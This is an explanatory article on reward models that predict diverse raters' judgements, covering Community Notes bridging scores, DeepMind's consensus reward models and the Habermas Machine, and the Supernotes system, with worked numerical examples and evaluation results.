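# Reward models that predict how diverse raters would judge unseen model outputs

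## Why new text has no bridging score, and how a model can estimate one

A bridging score is high only when people who usually disagree approve of the same item, such as a comment, a public statement or a fact-check. X, formerly Twitter, uses the best-known one to decide which notes appear under misleading posts. Computing a text's score requires ratings of that text from many people with different views. A language model in training writes more new texts than any group of people could read, so those texts have no ratings and therefore no bridging score.

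Several research groups have tried to predict how people would rate new text. Some have built models that estimate how strongly each member of a group would endorse a statement, based on opinions that person wrote earlier. Others estimate how X's volunteer raters would rate a note, or ask a language model to answer in the role of many different people. Developers then use the estimated approval in place of real ratings to choose among drafts or to train the model that writes them. Both uses depend on the predictions being accurate for texts and people absent from the data used to make them.

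### Reward models

A reward model scores text, and developers use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into a chat assistant. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers fit the reward model to those comparisons. The language model being trained, called the policy, then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization procedure adjusts the policy to produce higher-scoring answers. No person reads these new answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore describes reward models as proxy objectives. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged, generate n candidate answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a procedure called best-of-n.

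Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula for pairwise choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of texts A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. To build a reward model, developers usually add a small final layer to an existing language model so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and its answer. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the comparisons, which is large when the rejected answer scores well above the chosen one. The finished model can score any text, including text no person has seen.

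The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so the scores have no natural zero and no level that means "good enough". This is a problem when each person has a separate score, because finding the least satisfied member of a group requires putting the members' scores on a common scale, which the comparisons alone do not provide.

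The standard model gives each text one score, whoever is judging, and this is the larger difficulty for bridging. If 70% of comparisons favour A over B, the model scores A about 0.85 higher, whether every rater picks A seven times in ten or seven raters in ten always pick A and the other three always pick B. A bridging score has to distinguish a mild general preference from a split between camps, but pooling the comparisons discards the information needed to do so. A rater-conditioned reward model, which many papers call "personalized", keeps that information by taking facts about a particular rater as an additional input and predicting that rater's judgement.

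### How Community Notes computes a bridging score

The technology researcher Aviv Ovadya introduced the term "bridging-based ranking" in a 2022 white paper, for ranking systems that reward content diverse audiences receive well, even when the topic divides them. The practice is somewhat older. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) mention two precursors: a leaderboard of Twitter users whose posts drew likes from both Democrats and Republicans, and Polis, an online public consultation tool that groups participants by their votes and promotes statements that find agreement across the groups. Their own system, Birdwatch, began as a pilot on Twitter in January 2021 and later became Community Notes. Ovadya's white paper cited it as an example of bridging. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), Ovadya and Thorburn developed the idea into a general account in 2023.

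Contributors to Community Notes write short notes that add context to posts, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. One can picture the ratings as a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note, in which nearly all the cells are empty. The algorithm looks for a few numbers per row and per column that reproduce the filled cells, a technique known as matrix factorization. It models the rating that rater u gives note n as

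rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

The first term, μ, is the overall tendency of raters to mark notes helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports a value of 0.17 from a fit to the full public data. The rater intercept, i_u, measures leniency, or how readily a rater approves of notes in general. The rater factor, f_u, is a number learned from past ratings that places the rater on the main axis of disagreement, and f_n places the note on the same axis. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, i_n, is the bridging score, which measures the approval left after accounting for leniency and shared viewpoint.

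The algorithm infers the axis from the pattern of ratings, without being told who is left-wing or right-wing. The axis's direction is arbitrary, because flipping the sign of every factor leaves all the products unchanged. As *Two Fault Lines* observes, recommender systems fit much the same equation, but they use the product f_u·f_n to serve people items close to their own position, whereas Community Notes estimates the product to remove it.

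For example, suppose μ is 0.2 and four raters, all with intercepts of 0, rate two notes. Three of the raters have a rater factor of +1, and the fourth has a factor of −1.

| | Rater 1 (+1) | Rater 2 (+1) | Rater 3 (+1) | Rater 4 (−1) | Average rating | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.17 | 0.63 |

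The averages are identical. To get the intercepts by plain least squares, we first subtract 0.2 from every rating. The model predicts the remainder as i_n + f_n for Raters 1 to 3 and i_n − f_n for Rater 4, and the best fit sets each expression equal to the mean remainder on that side. For Note A, i_n + f_n = 0.8 and i_n − f_n = −0.2, so i_n is 0.30. For Note B, the two values are 0.47 and 0.8, so i_n is 0.63. The intercept is midway between the two sides' means, however many raters each side has, which is why Rater 4's objection lowers Note A's intercept so much.

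*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes the same quantity as the average of the ratings after subtracting each rater's leniency and viewpoint. For Note A, all four adjusted ratings equal exactly 0.30. The final average weights every rating equally, but a lone dissenter such as Rater 4 has extra influence because their rating also strongly affects the note factor used to adjust the ratings.

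The production algorithm adds regularization, a penalty on large parameter values, to least squares, so its numbers differ from those in the table. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty at 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still lists the same values. If we apply those penalties to the two notes and hold everything else in the example fixed, the intercepts become 0.29 and 0.60.

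The penalty matters much more when only one side has voted. Suppose Raters 1 to 3 all mark a third note helpful and Rater 4 never sees it. Any i_n and f_n that add up to 0.8 fit the ratings perfectly, so plain least squares cannot distinguish broad appeal from partisan appeal. Because the penalty on the intercept is five times the penalty on the factor, the model assigns most of the 0.8 to the factor, and the intercept is only about 0.13. A thousand more approvals from raters at +1 would not raise it above 0.134, because a higher score requires approval from raters with different viewpoints.

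A note is rated "Currently Rated Helpful" and shown to all users of X when its intercept is at least 0.40. Note B would pass and Note A would not, assuming both had enough ratings. The 2022 version of the algorithm fitted the model once, gave notes provisional labels, dropped raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, and fitted the model again. Together with a check on the notes that raters had written themselves, this removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) describes a later pipeline with the same basic sequence and an added model for the tags that raters attach. A predictor trained to reproduce final scores therefore learns the judgments of a filtered population, selected in part for agreeing with the provisional labels.

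Surveys of Twitter users outside the programme give some reason to think the intercept captures wider approval. In December 2021 Wojcik and colleagues compared notes chosen by matrix factorization with notes chosen by baseline methods, including a rule that required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". Democrats rated the matrix-factorization notes about three percentage points more helpful than the baseline selections, and Republicans about ten points more. Twitter users who saw the matrix-factorization notes were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. But the team used this survey of 38 notes to choose the algorithm, so the 41% figure probably overstates the effect. A new survey in April 2022 found a reduction of about 26%, although it also included notes below the Helpful threshold. Approval also differed by party, with nearly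 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans finding the selected notes helpful.

The single axis is a further simplification. When the Birdwatch team added a second factor, the error on held-out ratings fell only from 0.076 to 0.073, and X still uses one factor per rater and per note. Goyal and colleagues support this choice by citing the US Congress, where one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes, though Congress is a rather unusual population. A note that appeals to both left and right but divides people by country or religion can get a high intercept, because the model has no axis for that division.

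### The shortage of ratings

The formula doesn't use the text of a note, so it can't give a new text a usable score, however well it fits past ratings. The fit sets i_n and f_n from the note's own ratings. If there are none, only the penalty terms remain, and both numbers go to zero. The expected rating from each rater is then μ + i_u, whatever the note says.

Collecting ratings is slow even for notes that people write. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that a note effectively needs at least 10 ratings to reach Helpful status. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still marked as needing more ratings had fewer than 10. Raters are volunteers who mostly rate what they come across, and many posts have few readers.

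Training a policy requires many more ratings. One pass over 10,000 prompts with 16 sampled outputs each, an illustrative but unremarkable size, produces 160,000 texts. At 10 ratings per text, that requires 1.6 million ratings. The Birdwatch pilot gathered about 160,000 ratings in its first 45 weeks, a tenth of that number. Community Notes has since grown much larger, and the data that X published in June 2025 contain about 133 million ratings of 1.87 million notes by 1.15 million raters. At its average pace up to that date, the entire programme would still take nearly three weeks to collect 1.6 million ratings.

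Better statistical methods help only a little. Goyal and colleagues give more weight to raters whose ratings track note quality after accounting for viewpoint, and on high-traffic notes their method needs 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. Even if the full reduction carried over to the training example, it would still require about a million ratings. Those ratings would also go out of date, because each update changes the policy, which then no longer produces the texts that people have just rated.

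### Predicting the score or predicting the raters

A model that reads the text can estimate the missing score in two ways. In direct prediction, the model trains on past notes paired with their intercept or status and learns to predict that result for a new note. X's own AI note writer includes such a model, a version of the language model Grok that Miller and colleagues adapted to predict whether a draft will reach Helpful status. In per-rater prediction, a rater-conditioned reward model estimates how each member of a chosen set of raters would judge the text. An aggregation rule, meaning any method that turns many individual judgements into one score or one winner, then combines the estimates. A set of raters whose judgements a model predicts is called a predicted panel. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) favours per-rater prediction, with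 the expected note intercept as the reward for training AI note writers.

For Community Notes, the aggregation step is the same as in the worked example. Past ratings give μ and each rater's intercept and factor, the reward model predicts how the four raters would rate the note, and least squares gives the note's intercept.

Direct prediction is simpler and targets the quantity that matters. The target already reflects everything the production system does with ratings, including its filters and special rules, so nobody has to reimplement those steps. There is also only one prediction per text to get wrong. The drawback is that a single score leaves out how individual raters responded. If all four raters in the example had marked a note "somewhat helpful", its intercept would be exactly 0.30, the same as for Note A, which three raters liked and one rejected. A developer who sees only 0.30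 cannot tell whether everyone found the text just somewhat helpful or one camp rejected it, and the remedies would be quite different. Per-rater predictions distinguish the two cases and show who objects.

They also let an operator change the panel or the scoring rule afterwards. If the operator decides that too many of the raters come from one country, or wants to use the approval of the least satisfied group instead of the intercept, it can recompute the score from the existing predictions. With direct prediction, it would have to recompute the historical scores under the new rule and retrain the model, which works only if the old ratings include enough of the people the new rule gives weight to.

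The June 2025 release has at most one score per note for training a direct model, but an average of about 71 ratings per note for training a per-rater model. A per-rater model can also learn from notes that never reached a verdict, since each rating records a real judgement. Those notes can mislead a direct model trained on status, because "needs more ratings" covers both notes that split the raters and notes that hardly anyone saw. The model may learn to treat low visibility as a flaw in the text. The per-rater data are also incomplete because contributors choose what to rate, and Birdwatch contributors tended to rate material from the opposing political side. If a panel includes a predicted opinion from every rater on every text, many of those predictions are guesses about notes that the rater would not have chosen to rate.

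The main weakness of per-rater prediction is that errors in the predicted ratings accumulate in the score, and some affect it more than others. In the worked example, an error of 0.3 in the predicted rating of Rater 1 moves the intercept by 0.05, because that rater shares one side with two others. The same error for Rater 4, who is alone on the other side, moves it by 0.15. Suppose the model has learned what people in general like but little about how they differ, and it predicts the overall average of 0.75 for Rater 4 on Note A, where the true rating is 0. The intercept rises from 0.30 to 0.675. Note A, which one side rejects, then scores above Note B, which both sides approve of, even though the model predicted the other three ratings exactly. Accuracy averaged over raters is therefore a poor guide to whether a predicted bridging score is sound, and accuracy on the smaller side of a disagreement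 is a better one.

A larger panel removes some of this error. If the mistakes for different raters are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error of a mean over 100 raters is a tenth of the error for one. Mistakes shared across the whole panel do not cancel. If the model overrates confident prose for every rater, the predicted intercept for such prose will be too high, and adding raters will make it look more stable without correcting the bias. Direct prediction can have the same bias, but provides no individual predictions to check for it. Under either design, a policy in training will move towards texts the predictor overrates. This can lead to over-optimization, where the predicted score keeps rising after the real judgement has stopped improving or begun to fall.

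## Predicting agreement from written opinions: DeepMind's consensus models

A per-rater model needs some information about each rater. Community Notes can use years of past ratings, but a person who has just joined has none. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2022) instead used a short written opinion on the question under discussion, which a newcomer can supply in five minutes. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, they trained a reward model that takes one person's opinion and a draft statement and predicts how much that person would agree with the draft. A program can use these predictions for every member of a small group to choose the draft that the group as a whole should like best.

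### Training on opinions and ratings

The team needed questions on which people in the United Kingdom disagree, such as whether to renationalise the railways. They wrote 152 themselves and prompted Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to generate 3,500 more. They read them all and kept 2,922, dropping any that were nonsensical, too technical or likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory answers. The disagreements in the data are therefore probably milder than many in real politics. The team trained on 2,320 of the questions and set aside the rest as two test sets, one with 300 questions on topics covered in training and one with 302 questions on 14 other topics.

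Participants came from an online recruitment platform and worked in groups of four or five. Each wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words on the question. Chinchilla received the question and the group's opinions and drafted statements that the group might accept. In training sessions, it also drafted statements from only some of the opinions, so that the models would learn to handle groups of different sizes. Participants were not told about this. Each participant then rated six drafts for agreement and quality on seven-point scales. They rated each draft twice, and the team discarded the ratings of the roughly one third of participants whose two sets of ratings matched poorly.

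To improve the drafting model, the team fine-tuned Chinchilla on drafts with an average quality rating above 5, which means they continued its training with these drafts as examples to reproduce. They ignored agreement at this step because they wanted the model to keep producing a range of positions. They used the agreement ratings to train the reward model. One person's six ratings yield 15 pairs of drafts, and the team kept the pairs whose ratings differed by more than one point, for a total of 10,434 pairs over two rounds of data collection.

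The reward model, another copy of Chinchilla, uses the Bradley–Terry formula with the opinion as an extra input. If r(q, o, A) is the score of draft A on question q for a person with opinion o, the probability that this person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(q, o, A) − r(q, o, B)).

The drafting model takes all the opinions as input at once, while the reward model takes only one and runs separately for each member of the group. The reward model can therefore predict agreement for a person who has never rated anything, if that person has written something on the question. This requirement suits public consultations but not Community Notes, whose raters don't write about each post before judging the notes under it.

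### Turning individual scores into a choice

Once the system has drafted 16 statements and scored each one for every member, it has to pick a winner. Bakker and colleagues used social welfare functions as the aggregation rule. Economists use these functions to combine the utilities of individuals, meaning how well each person fares, into one number for the group. The family in the paper has a single parameter, α, which sets how much the function penalizes inequality. For n people with positive scores u_1 to u_n,

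W_α = [(1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)) for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1, and

W_1 = (u_1 × u_2 × … × u_n)^(1/n).

At α = 0, W is the ordinary average, which the paper calls utilitarian. As α grows, low scores count for more. At α = 1, W is the geometric mean, known as Bernoulli–Nash, and in the limit it equals the lowest score in the group. That limit is the Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for whatever arrangement is best for the worst-off person.

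In the following example, each of the three rules picks a different draft.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Lowest score (α → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 7 | 7 | 2 | **5.33** | 4.61 | 2 |
| Draft B | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.00 | **4.76** | 3 |
| Draft C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | **4** |

Draft A delights two people and annoys Person 3. Draft B pleases those two slightly less but leaves Person 3 less unhappy. Draft C leaves everyone lukewarm and wins only when α is above about 4. An operator can change α without retraining anything, because the function is applied only after the reward model has produced its scores.

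The formula requires everyone's scores to be on a common scale, which pairwise comparisons do not provide. If 3 were added to all of Person 3's scores, for example, the model would fit the training data equally well. Draft A would still have the highest average, but the drafts' lowest scores would become 5, 6 and 4, and the Rawlsian winner would change from C to B. Bakker and colleagues say they assume comparable scores for simplicity. Because one network produces all the scores, their levels may be roughly comparable, but the training objective does not require this.

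### Tests on new people and new questions

The team recruited new participants for every session, so all the evaluations involve people and questions absent from the training data. Bakker and colleagues show the reward model's accuracy in a chart but don't give the figure in the text. They report that the model picked the draft a person preferred more often than six simple rules did, including choosing the longer draft or the one that shared the most words with the person's opinion. The second round of data raised accuracy by only about 1%. None of the six rules is an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs without the opinions, so the comparison cannot show how much of the accuracy comes from using the person's opinion rather than from predicting what people generally like.

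The team tested the whole system by its win rate against other systems, which is the share of groups whose members agreed more, on average, with its statements than with the other system's, ignoring ties. In an experiment with 224 participants, the full system beat Chinchilla prompted with a few examples 80% of the time and Chinchilla prompted without examples 82% of the time. A version with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on data from the large one, also beat both prompted models about three times in four.

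On questions that divided the group, the full system produced a statement with unanimous support in 40.8% of cases, compared with 31.9% for a single draft from the same fine-tuned model, without the reward model's selection. The figures for the two prompted models were 31.6% and 33.8%. Fine-tuning alone therefore did not increase unanimity, and the improvement came from choosing among 16 drafts. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, but a regression on the individual agreement ratings also favours the full system (p = 0.011). On the unfamiliar topics, its advantage over the single draft was, if anything, larger. Those groups were also less divided to begin with, with at least one dissenter on 37% of their questions, compared with 51% on the familiar topics.

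Participants also preferred the best of three generated statements to the best of the other members' own opinions 65% of the time, and 59.5% of the time on unfamiliar topics. Those opinions are a fairly weak baseline, because nobody had written them to win over the group.

In one of the paper's examples, three group members opposed a ban on smoking in the home, though one of them made an exception for homes with children, and a fourth supported it. The selected statement favoured a ban in public places but not at home, and received ratings of 5, 7, 3 and 7. A draft produced without selection proposed a ban where children are present and received 4, 6, 2 and 4. The selected statement had a higher average and a higher lowest rating, but it still sided with the majority. In another example, about subsidies for house prices, the selected text was one opening sentence followed by one participant's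 opinion copied word for word, which shows that a statement can receive a high predicted score without synthesising the group's views.

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the statements appealed to their particular group or would have pleased anyone. They compared members whose opinions were used to write a statement with members whose opinions the program had silently left out. Those left out agreed less with the statement, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73), while their quality ratings hardly differed. So the system uses the specific opinions. But an omitted opinion is also missing from the drafting model's prompt, and that alone could produce the gap, so the experiment supports the system as a whole more than the reward model's predictions for individual members.

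The team also ran the system with the utilitarian, Bernoulli–Nash and Rawlsian rules, and found that the choice made no reliable difference to the ratings. The one contrast that stood out was that statements selected by the utilitarian rule had a higher minimum rating than those selected by the Rawlsian rule, which is meant to raise the minimum. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian rule already raises the agreement of dissenters, so all three rules tend to favour similar statements. Another possible explanation is that the levels of the scores are uncertain, which affects the lowest score much more than the average. A reward model that had mostly learned what everyone likes would also give this result. On this evidence, adjusting α to favour the worst-off member would not have helped that member.

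### The Habermas Machine

Two years later, a larger DeepMind team described a successor in *Science*. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) calls it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It still uses separate drafting and reward models but replaces the welfare function with an election.

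The drafting model, again a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, writes 16 candidate statements from the group's opinions. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the statements. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to select one statement. The program repeats this process several times, usually four, and shows the selected statements to the participants. They rank these statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their rankings. Each participant then writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the opinions, the critiques and the first winner to draft and select revised statements, which the participants also rank. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the winning revision. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

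The Schulze method compares every pair of candidates by counting how many voters rank one above the other. A candidate that beats every other wins, but sometimes there isn't one. Suppose nine people vote on statements A, B and C, with four ranking them A, B, C; three ranking them B, C, A; and two ranking them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The method resolves this cycle by comparing chains of victories, each measured by its weakest link. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, which is more than the 5 votes for C's direct win over A. A's direct win over B has 6 votes, while the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 5. A therefore wins, as it would if the narrowest majority, C's over A, were ignored.

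Tessler and colleagues chose a voting rule that is independent of clones, meaning that adding near-copies of a candidate does not split its vote. A language model that writes 16 statements from the same five opinions will produce many near-copies. If each person voted only for their favourite, five versions of a popular statement could divide its supporters and let a less popular statement win.

To compare the system with human mediators, the team recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but the team trained them and promised a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, and they endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. The machine's statements were longer, about 126 words against 105, but the difference in endorsement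 remained after the team adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. This comparison had no critique stage, so it tests only the drafting and selection.

The team also ran ablations, which compare a full system with versions that lack one component. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later paper on the system's democratic uses, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the statements' high endorsement to the simulated election, which combines the predicted rankings with the voting rule. This fits the 2022 result, where selection accounted for the rise in unanimity. However, removing the election removes both the personal predictions and the benefit that any sensible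 way of picking the best of 16 drafts would bring. Separating the two would require comparing the election with selection by one general score.

### Critiques and the weight of the minority

Participants preferred the revised statement to the first winner in 64% to 68% of final choices across three sets of groups. They might have favoured the later text only because they had put more work into it, so the team ran 50 more groups in which everyone wrote critiques but the system ignored them for some of the statements. Statements that took the critiques into account still ranked higher.

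Tessler and colleagues measured how much each side influenced the text of the statements. A sentence encoder, a model that converts text into a list of numbers, placed every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree" for the question. The team then calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would match the group statement's position on that line. The minority made up 29% of the members on average. Its opinions had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The team's explanation is that the first statement leans towards the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's view.

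The measure is fairly rough, since a person's position on the line explains only about 41% of the variation in the stance they reported beforehand. It also measures where a statement stands, not whether the minority accepts it. But the result suggests why critiques are valuable in a system built on predictions. The reward model uses a person's critique along with their original opinion to predict their second ranking, so someone whose views were poorly reflected in the first statement can supply the missing information.

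Participants' opinions also change during a session. After deliberating, groups were about eight percentage points closer to agreement, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 100 (unanimity). In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. An opinion written at the start is therefore a slightly outdated guide to what its author will endorse an hour later.

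### Rankings or summed scores

In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues explain why they abandoned welfare functions. Adding up scores assumes that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, which they call questionable, and it may reward people who exaggerate. In the earlier example, suppose Person 3's scores for drafts A, B and C change from 2, 3 and 4 to 2, 5 and 8, either because the reward model stretches them or because Person 3 exaggerated. The totals change from 16, 15 and 12 to 16, 17 and 16, and the utilitarian winner moves from A to B. Person 3 still ranks the drafts in the same order, so the election is unaffected.

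Rankings omit how strongly people prefer one draft to another, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a bridging score. With the original scores, Persons 1 and 2 rank the drafts A, B, C and Person 3 ranks them C, B, A. Draft A beats each of the others by two votes to one and wins the Schulze election, however much Person 3 dislikes it. Draft B, the compromise, loses because the rankings do not record that the majority would give up little by accepting it. The Schulze method counts how many people prefer each draft and does not balance the two sides of a dispute as the note intercept in Community Notes does. Any common ground the Habermas Machine finds comes from the compromises the drafting model proposes and from people's objections to the first result, since the voting rule itself offers a minority little protection.

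Rankings also do not remove the incentive to misrepresent one's opinion. The reward model infers each participant's vote in the simulated election from a paragraph they wrote. A participant could write a more extreme opinion than they hold to change their predicted ranking, or to influence the drafting model, which reads the same paragraph. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes sincere input. They expect that some people could learn to manipulate it through repeated use, and they call for adversarial testing and ways to detect insincere opinions.

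### Are the predicted rankings fair and faithful?

The 2026 paper compares the reward model to the act of voting and the aggregation rule to the count. Even a perfect count gives an unjust result if some voters struggle with a confusing ballot. Tessler and colleagues therefore ask that the reward model be equally accurate for everyone (fairness) and acceptably accurate for each person (faithfulness). They doubt that any model will predict preferences perfectly, and they consider systematic errors the harder problem. Language models may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, in which case an election would favour articulate participants even though every member formally has one vote.

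The evidence on how well the model predicts the views of small subgroups is indirect. People over 65 were under-represented in the training data. Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region, and endorsement was about as high as in the other groups. The model could still predict poorly for a small subgroup when average endorsement is high, and the team says targeted evaluations of subgroups are still necessary.

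They suggest several remedies. The system could account for uncertainty by running the election with a range of possible rankings for each person instead of a single best guess, or use counting rules whose results a few wrong predictions cannot easily change. It could also ask participants to clarify when a prediction is uncertain, or show them their predicted rankings to correct. The first two remedies help with random errors but not with a bias that affects everyone who writes in a certain way. Showing people their predicted rankings is the most direct test because they can check their own votes, but reviewing 16 statements is laborious.

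More varied training data would help too, because the small reward model's advantage over Gemini 1.5 Pro depends on whose preferences the data contain. The small model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini, a much larger Google model from 2024 that the team prompted without further training. Tessler and colleagues attribute this to the small model's training on human preferences for this task.

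### Objections and replies

Some critics object to any use of prediction and automated drafting in deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Participants in the DeepMind experiments never spoke to one another and interacted only with the machine. Tessler and colleagues concede that this loses some of the trust and empathy that can develop when people meet in person. They reply that private exchanges also reduce the pressure to say what others want to hear, and that a digital process can include people who would never be invited to an in-person meeting. In their view, whether an agreement lasts without personal contact is still an empirical question, and a one-hour experiment with no real decision at stake could not answer it.

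Spang and Coeckelbergh challenge the system's fairness in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, a letter responding to the *Science* paper. If the question is whether to close a village school, for example, the simulated election gives the same weight to a parent and to someone who rarely visits the village. The votes could be weighted, because the aggregation rule is separate from the predictions, and the 2026 paper mentions amplifying minority voices in this way. But someone would have to decide who has more at stake, and participants would have a reason to claim that they do.

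The machine may also push people towards the majority. Support for the initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and support for the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no link between the share of statements leaning towards the majority and later changes of mind. They take this as evidence that people responded to the content of the statements rather than to repeated exposure to one side. The test relies on the same sentence encoder as the minority weights, and *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, calls this kind of analysis rather ad hoc. Because the measure is rough, the null result offers little reassurance about using the system in a contested political setting.

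The system also cannot check facts, so a group of misinformed people may receive a well-written but inaccurate statement. The *Science* paper responds that other democratic procedures share this weakness, and that organizers should use the system within a larger process that includes balanced recruitment and expert testimony.

Participants' votes guard against some prediction errors. If the reward model overrates a statement, the group can rank it last, criticize it or prefer another in the final choice. But with four simulated elections of 16 drafts each, participants read only 4 of 64 drafts, so they never see a good compromise that the reward model wrongly ranks low. A developer who used the same predictions as a reward for training a policy would have no such vote to catch errors.

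## Predicting note ratings from rating histories: Supernotes

Community Notes raters leave a record of votes rather than written opinions. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2025) used that record to predict how particular raters would judge an unrated note. Their program drafts many versions of a note, predicts how a panel of raters would vote on each, and keeps the version with the highest predicted note intercept. The general scheme resembles that of the DeepMind systems, which Bakker also worked on.

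The aim was to show readers useful information that X never displays. On 91% of posts with a proposed note, no note gains enough support from raters with different views to appear. De and colleagues suggest that some notes are one-sided and put off half of their readers, while in other cases the relevant facts are scattered over several notes, none of which is enough by itself. For example, one post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One note pointed to a Supreme Court ruling on student loans, another scoffed that he had no such power, and a third reported a plan to ban medical debt from credit reports. The program merged the ruling and the plan into two neutral sentences and left out the scoffing. De and colleagues call such a merged note a Supernote.

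### Drafting the candidates

For each post, De and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, write 100 candidate notes. Its prompt contained the post, some of the existing notes and the tags that raters had attached to them. They included only notes that still needed more ratings and whose writers had called the post misleading, and they varied the selection and order between drafts to get a wider range of candidates. They instructed the model to write at most 280 characters, add no new facts and win agreement from raters with diverse opinions.

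The program then used GPT-4o-mini to reject candidates that were not neutral or that speculated, and simple rules to reject those that were too long or contained broken or new links. Invalid links were the most common fault and eliminated 8% of candidates, compared with 22% when the team used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fewer than 2% failed the checks for argumentative or unclear language, although GPT-4o-mini was checking text it had written itself.

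None of these checks establishes that a note is true. The program takes its facts from the existing notes and does not open the pages they cite, so it can repeat their mistakes in a well-written note. De and colleagues list checking the sources as future work.

### Predicting a vote from the text and two numbers

The team's rater-conditioned reward model, which they call a personalized helpfulness model, takes 1,026 numbers as input. An OpenAI embedding model, a text encoder like the one in the Habermas Machine study, produces 512 for the post and 512 for the note. The other two are the rater's factor and intercept, which the Community Notes algorithm computes from that person's past votes. From these inputs, a neural network with ten progressively smaller layers predicts the probabilities that the rater would vote "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

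The network predicts votes on X's own scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, so it avoids the arbitrary score levels of the 2022 DeepMind model.

For each candidate note, the program draws a "simulated jury" uniformly at random from all the raters in the Community Notes data. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) had proposed letting developers specify which people or groups determine a model's output. As alternatives to a uniform draw, De and colleagues mention choosing raters who are likely to rate the note, or choosing a more polarized jury for sensitive political posts. They do not report how many raters a jury contains.

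The program predicts each panel member's vote and fits the candidate's note intercept to those votes by least squares, as in the earlier example with four raters. The candidate with the highest intercept becomes the Supernote. De and colleagues prefer the intercept to a plain average of the votes because it is usually lower, which reduces false positives, and because X's threshold of 0.40 keeps its usual meaning.

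### Why the program samples votes

The network outputs probabilities, but the least-squares step takes votes as input. De and colleagues draw each panel member's vote at random according to these probabilities, so a member with a 60% chance of voting "helpful" does so in about six draws out of ten. They also tested giving each member their most likely vote, and compared the intercepts from both methods with those that the Community Notes algorithm computed from real ratings. The intercepts were off by an average of 0.09 with sampled votes and 0.16 with the most likely votes (mean absolute error).

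Taking each panel member's most likely vote produces too many "helpful" votes. Suppose every member has a 60% chance of voting "helpful", a 10% chance of "somewhat helpful" and a 30% chance of "not helpful". The most likely vote is "helpful" for everyone, so the average is 1, whereas real raters with these probabilities would average 0.65. In the team's data, a unanimously "helpful" panel gives an intercept of about 0.6. Lowering every vote by 0.35 to match the real average lowers the intercept by the same amount, to about 0.25. Using the most likely votes would therefore place the note well above the 0.40 threshold instead of well below it.

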